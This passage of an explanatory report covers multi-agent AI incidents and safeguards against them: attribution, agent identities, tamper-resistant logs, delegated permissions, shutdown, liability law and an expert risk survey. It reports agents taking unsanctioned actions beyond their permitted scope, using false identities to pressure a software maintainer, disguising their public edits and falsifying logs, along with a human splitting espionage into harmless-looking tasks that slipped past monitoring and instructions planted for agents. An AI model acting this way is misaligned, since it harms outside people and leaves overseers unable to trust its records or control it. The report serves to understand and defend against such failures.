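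| Restore agents to the moment before they read the board, then show some a working method and others only that peers are taking part | Whether the method or the peers' example matters more |

Researchers would have to repeat each test many times and use a different model, since OpenAI has withdrawn the one behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious choice, and the investigators' set of transcripts includes more than 120 from it. But the withdrawn model had trained while an earlier message board was available, so it might have been easier to influence than Sol.

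### Several agents using the same accounts

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which account names did not reliably identify who had acted. AISI was running a security test with seven models and had deliberately given the agents internet access. On 28 July 2026, its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff read the activity of the agent involved and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

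In the most serious case, an agent created several false identities and used them to pressure a project's maintainer, who refused, to accept its code. An agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An outsider tracing these actions by account name could therefore have mistaken one agent for several people, or several agents for one.

AISI doesn't explain how it matched each action to a run, but it had the advantage of starting from the runs. If a run's transcript contains the step that posted a message, that run produced the message, whichever account the message appeared under. The transcripts were also more reliable than the public pages, where the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so falsified transcripts seem less likely here than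 in the July attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some agents reused what an earlier one had left, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the nine Mythos 5 runs should not be counted as nine independent decisions to break the rules. AISI could find out how much the leftover material mattered by repeating the later runs with and without it.

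Another possible cause is a mistake in the instructions, which in several runs led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. But agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had the information they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI attributes the actions to the agents, but accepts that its choices helped make them possible. These descriptions are compatible because Willison names the organisation accountable for the test, while AISI names the systems that acted. AISI had given the agents internet access without telling them not to deceive people, so it still shares responsibility even when investigators identify the run that took the actions.

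### A human who divided the work

A person can also divide a harmful job among agents so that no single part looks harmful. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains that the group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking tasks for other Claude agents, and that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this. He also cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed against such attacks.

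Suppose one agent lists the computers on a network, a second checks whether some passwords still work, and a third summarises documents. A company's own security staff might ask for any of these tasks. An investigator could attribute every step to the right agent and still not see that together they form an attack. To see that, the investigator would have to join the three transcripts and trace them back to whoever assigned the work.

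An AI provider can normally connect its agents' sessions to a customer account. Connecting the account to a person is harder, because that person may have stolen it or registered under a false name, and connecting the person to an organisation is harder still. A name like GTG-1002 may be only an investigator's label for activity that seems to have one source. Anderson doesn't give Anthropic's evidence for identifying the group, so his account is better evidence of how the operator divided the work than of who the operator was. An independent check would need evidence from outside Anthropic, such as traces on a victim's network that match the accounts' activity, much as Hugging Face's records matched OpenAI's.

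## Proposed safeguards, records and liability rules

Investigators of the 2026 incidents had to rely on whatever evidence survived, including some from logs that agents had been able to alter. Most proposed safeguards would put limits and reliable records in place before anything goes wrong.

Reid and colleagues group safeguards by whether they prevent a failure, limit the damage once it has begun, or test whether other safeguards work. Identities and logs don't stop failures by themselves, but many of the other measures depend on them. Their framework doesn't prescribe particular measures, because the choice depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much the measure costs. Monitoring agents one at a time can miss what they do jointly, so many of the measures apply to the whole group or to the connections between agents.

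### Separating agents, or narrowing what passes between them

An operator can stop agents influencing one another by removing whatever they share. For example, giving each of OpenAI's test runs its own copy of the package repository would have closed the channel the agents used in July. Agents quickly got around OpenAI's earlier repairs. This is good evidence that blocking known routes isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well full separation would have worked.

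The main objection to isolation is that it removes the benefits of cooperation. This is a serious loss for a team of agents writing one program, but matters little for test runs like OpenAI's, which had no legitimate need for contact. Separating those runs would have required only some storage and maintenance. Isolation can also cause harm, as when Anthropic's agents had no way to take turns and flooded a job queue.

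If agents need to communicate, an operator can require them to fill in a form instead of writing free text. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks an assistant agent for a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent. The request doesn't specify a departure airport or travel class, so the booking agent guesses and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would see the empty fields and ask. Forms may be worthwhile for reliability alone, since Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of multi-agent failures came from poor coordination between agents.

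Forms also leave less room for hidden messages or malicious instructions, but they can't exclude them. An agent can still signal through the values it enters, much as sellers can signal through prices. Software could also paraphrase each message before delivery. This can block many hidden signals, but not all, and it may lose details the receiving agent needs.

### One identity for each agent

If agents A and B in the payment failure had used separate accounts, the log would have shown which of them made each change. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for every running instance, because fifty copies of one model would otherwise share a name. Each identity should be traceable to a named person who is responsible for the agent, and no agent should use a person's login. Reid and colleagues consider the technology mature enough for use within one organisation. The extra work is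 mostly administrative, since someone has to issue, limit and cancel credentials for agents that may exist for only a few minutes.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues extended the idea to agents that deal with outsiders. They compare an agent's identifier to an aircraft's registration, which leads to information about that aircraft and others of its type. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to check its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues also propose shared systems that would link agents to the people behind them, carry agents' traffic separately from other traffic, and undo harmful actions. Most of these proposals are untested.

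An identifier works only if others insist on seeing it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent used false identities to pressure a maintainer. A reliable identifier inside the institute's own systems would not have warned the maintainer, because the public site let the agent open new accounts.

Identifiers also threaten privacy. Suppose a woman's agent contacts a fertility clinic, compares loans and arranges a job interview. If the agent shows the same identifier each time, the clinic, lender and employer could combine their records and learn a lot about her, even if the identifier doesn't include her name. A new identifier for each transaction would prevent this but would also let an agent escape a ban or a bad reputation. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it has enough money without revealing the balance. These proofs limit what the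 agent discloses in each exchange, but they don't stop people from linking exchanges made under the same identifier.

Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified when an agent could have a large effect, such as by making payments or contacting people. Limiting identifiers to those uses would leave ordinary browsing anonymous. It would not solve the problem for the woman in the example, because her agent was contacting people about sensitive subjects.

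### Records and permissions

A log is much more useful if the agents it describes can't falsify it. Some agents falsified their logs in July. An operator can prevent some tampering by keeping the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits. Reid and colleagues recommend recording what each agent received, how it interpreted that input, and what it did. The closest test of whether fuller records help is the TraceElephant benchmark, where they made an automated investigator much better at finding the decisive step.

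Reid and colleagues also propose labelling shared files with their author and the evidence behind them. In the AI Village, such a label would have shown that an agent had made up the "contact list". A stricter version labels each piece of data and keeps the label through every later step, so that an investigator can trace a bad instruction to its source.

Full records are expensive to store and time-consuming to read, and they collect private information in one place. They also don't settle causation. With perfect logs of the payment failure, an investigator would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

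Permissions can limit what agents do for one another. Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare a pay review, and the agent delegates parts of the job to two others. It could let one read a single department's salaries for an hour and let the other send email only to the manager. If the first then asked the second to send the salaries elsewhere, the second would not have permission. Reid and colleagues call for permissions to be narrowed in this way each time work is delegated. They also want agents to check their authority before every sensitive action, because the manager may have withdrawn it since the job began.

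These checks slow the work, and someone has to specify in advance what each agent may do. A chain of delegation also doesn't record influence that passes through a shared file without a request, and it can be complete even when the purpose is harmful. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, a chain leading back to the hackers would have helped an investigator connect the tasks, but it would not have shown any one agent that its task was part of an attack.

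### Limits, shutdown and mixed models

A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit the group unless the operator also limits the total. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. A group limit could slow all the agents as use approached a threshold and pause the system above it. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't stay just below it, but secrecy makes planning harder for honest users.

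Limiting the number of agents reduces the chance that a few of them will combine to do harm. In the earlier example, where a plan needs only two participants, cutting the group from 1,200 agents to 100 would lower the plan's chance of success from near certainty to about 26%, which is still high. A limit may help less when the agents are copies of one model.

Human reviewers can handle only a limited number of requests. If each of 50 agents asks for approval 20 times an hour and each request takes two minutes to review, the company needs 34 reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A company could run this test cheaply before relying on human approval.

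To stop a whole group of agents, an operator needs a list of its members, a shutdown command that reaches sub-agents, and time limits that stop any agents the command misses. The UK AI Security Institute ended all its runs within an hour of an alert, which shows that one organisation can do this when it controls every machine. A shutdown should also remove what the agents leave behind, so that later agents can't reuse it as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI also withdrew the research model behind most of the attack, which prevents another incident with that model but also rules out re-running the model.

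Stopping the agents can leave work half finished and interrupts those that did nothing wrong. Trading halts similarly disrupt every trader. An operator can reduce the disruption by saving regular checkpoints, but restoring one doesn't undo payments or messages that have already left the organisation.

Models from different developers are less likely to share the same faults, and an operator can use them within a group or to monitor it. The operator then has more suppliers to manage, and some of the models may be weaker. The evidence for the benefit is mixed. In *Mind Viruses*, a belief in AI dominance spread among agents on some models but not others, so a mixed group might have contained it better. But the belief in the false contact list spread through the AI Village even though it already had models from several companies. Reid and colleagues conclude that diversity can weaken a chain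 of errors without preventing it.

### When the agents belong to different organisations

When one organisation runs every agent, which Reid and colleagues call "singular governance", it can adopt any of these measures on its own. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment and have agreed to common rules, as in an online marketplace. The table compares the two.

| Measure | One organisation | Several organisations with common rules |
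|---|---|---|
| Separating services | Can divide or remove a shared service | Can restrict agents to monitored channels, but needs some common service |
| Identity for each agent | Issues and cancels every identity | Need a common register or a way to check one another's identities |
| Protected records | Can keep one log for the whole system | Each log ends at the organisation's boundary unless the rules require sharing |
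| Chain of delegation | Sets every permission | Must agree on what words such as "authorised" mean |
| Limits on the group | Sets the total | The operator of the environment must enforce a total |
| Shutdown | Can stop every agent | Each stops its own, and the operator can suspend accounts |
| Different models | Chooses them | May not know which models the others use |

A company normally wants to prevent errors in its own systems, but it profits if its pricing agent helps keep prices high. If it limits its agent's use of a shared resource, it may only leave more for competitors. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the common rules should require controls on such behaviour and that the operator of the environment should look for patterns across all participants. Competitors may be reluctant to share records, but they can share less than the full data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank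 messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer information.

Open environments have no common rules, so an organisation has to protect itself. It can restrict its agents to approved services and treat instructions from outsiders as untrusted text. A risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues found 506 attempts to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook in 72 hours. An approved list makes an agent safer but much less useful for tasks such as finding a new supplier. Without one, an organisation may not realise that its agents have left the environment it governs. In a demonstration, the security company Zenity Labs got an agent to accept messages from a bot that the agent's owner did not control.

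### Who pays when nobody can prove the cause

Suppose a family goes away for a week in January. An agent made by firm A controls their heating, and one made by firm B controls their water supply. A's agent turns off the heating to save money. The water stays on, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the flood causes 40,000 euros of damage. A's log contains a message asking B's agent to shut off the water, but B's log has no record of it. Either A's agent never sent the message, the message got lost on the way, or B's agent received it and did nothing.

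Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the parties liable for the same damage. That party can then ask the others for their shares. If A and B are both liable and B is bankrupt, the family can still recover everything from A. But the rule applies only to parties that are already liable. If a court thinks A's agent and B's agent are equally likely to have failed, the family hasn't shown that either firm was more likely than not to blame, and the family could lose against both.

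Some courts have made an exception. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. But both hunters had been careless, while in the flood only one firm might be at fault.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive allows several presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut.

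| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker doesn't hand over relevant evidence after a court orders it to | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
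| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If B had the missing message and withheld it, the court would presume that B's product was defective. But B has to disclose only evidence that it has, so if its agent kept no record of incoming messages, B could argue that it had nothing to hand over. The rule therefore gives firms a good reason to produce the logs they have but a weaker reason to keep logs in the first place.

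Suppose instead that both firms hand over complete logs and the logs still conflict. The last presumption might help, but the family has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The directive doesn't say how likely, so the family can't count on the presumption if the competing explanations are equally plausible.

The family might do better to argue that both products were badly designed. A's agent turned off the heating in freezing weather without confirming that the water was off, and B's agent left the water on in an unheated house. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. If both products were defective and either precaution would have prevented the flood, both defects caused it. The family could then recover all 40,000 euros from either firm without knowing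 what happened to the message. National law would govern how the firms divided the cost. Their Shapley shares would be 20,000 euros each, but a court could choose a different split.

The directive would not help most of the victims described earlier. Only individuals can claim, so neither Hugging Face nor the payment company could use it to recover its costs. Individuals can claim only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to property they don't use exclusively for work. The directive mainly covers companies that make or supply products, so a business that only runs an agent it bought will usually face claims under contracts or national negligence law instead.

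Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing an environment agree in advance on how to allocate liability, who will arbitrate disputes, and how long the parties have to cancel large transactions. They also suggest that each organisation assign accountability to a role, such as the owner of a system, so that someone is answerable even when no single agent's action was decisive. These agreements can bind only those who sign them, so an injured outsider would have to rely on the law.

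### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risks such as conflict, collusion and cascading failures. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants see the others' anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own.

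Experts did not rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe, and these risks were also not among the five most common choices when experts could name their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, named by 27%.

Experts did not consider the lower-ranked risks small. Saeri and colleagues asked them how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. Even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was at least 5% for every risk. It was above 10% for five risks, but multi-agent risks were not among them.

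These figures are the participants' beliefs and may be too high. Only the 109 of 272 experts who said they knew about multi-agent risks estimated how severe those risks were. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The survey also ended months before the July 2026 attack, so it can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

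The ranking also depends on the categories. One participant described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". The attack on Hugging Face, for example, could count as a multi-agent failure, a cyberattack or an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. An expert worried about that kind of event might have chosen one of the other categories, which would make multi-agent risks look less important than the expert thought they were.

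The survey is of little help in choosing among safeguards because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work. They also left the meaning of "pragmatic" precautions open, so participants may have imagined quite different policies. When asked who should act, experts gave the main responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

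Saeri and colleagues use multi-agent risks as an example of a disagreement that more data won't settle. The disagreement is over whether companies that supply computing and networks should be responsible for what agents do on them. One participant thought these companies had a large responsibility because they could require agents to prove their identity before making sensitive requests. In the burst pipe case, a court would face a similar question if the missing message had disappeared on a network that neither firm ran.
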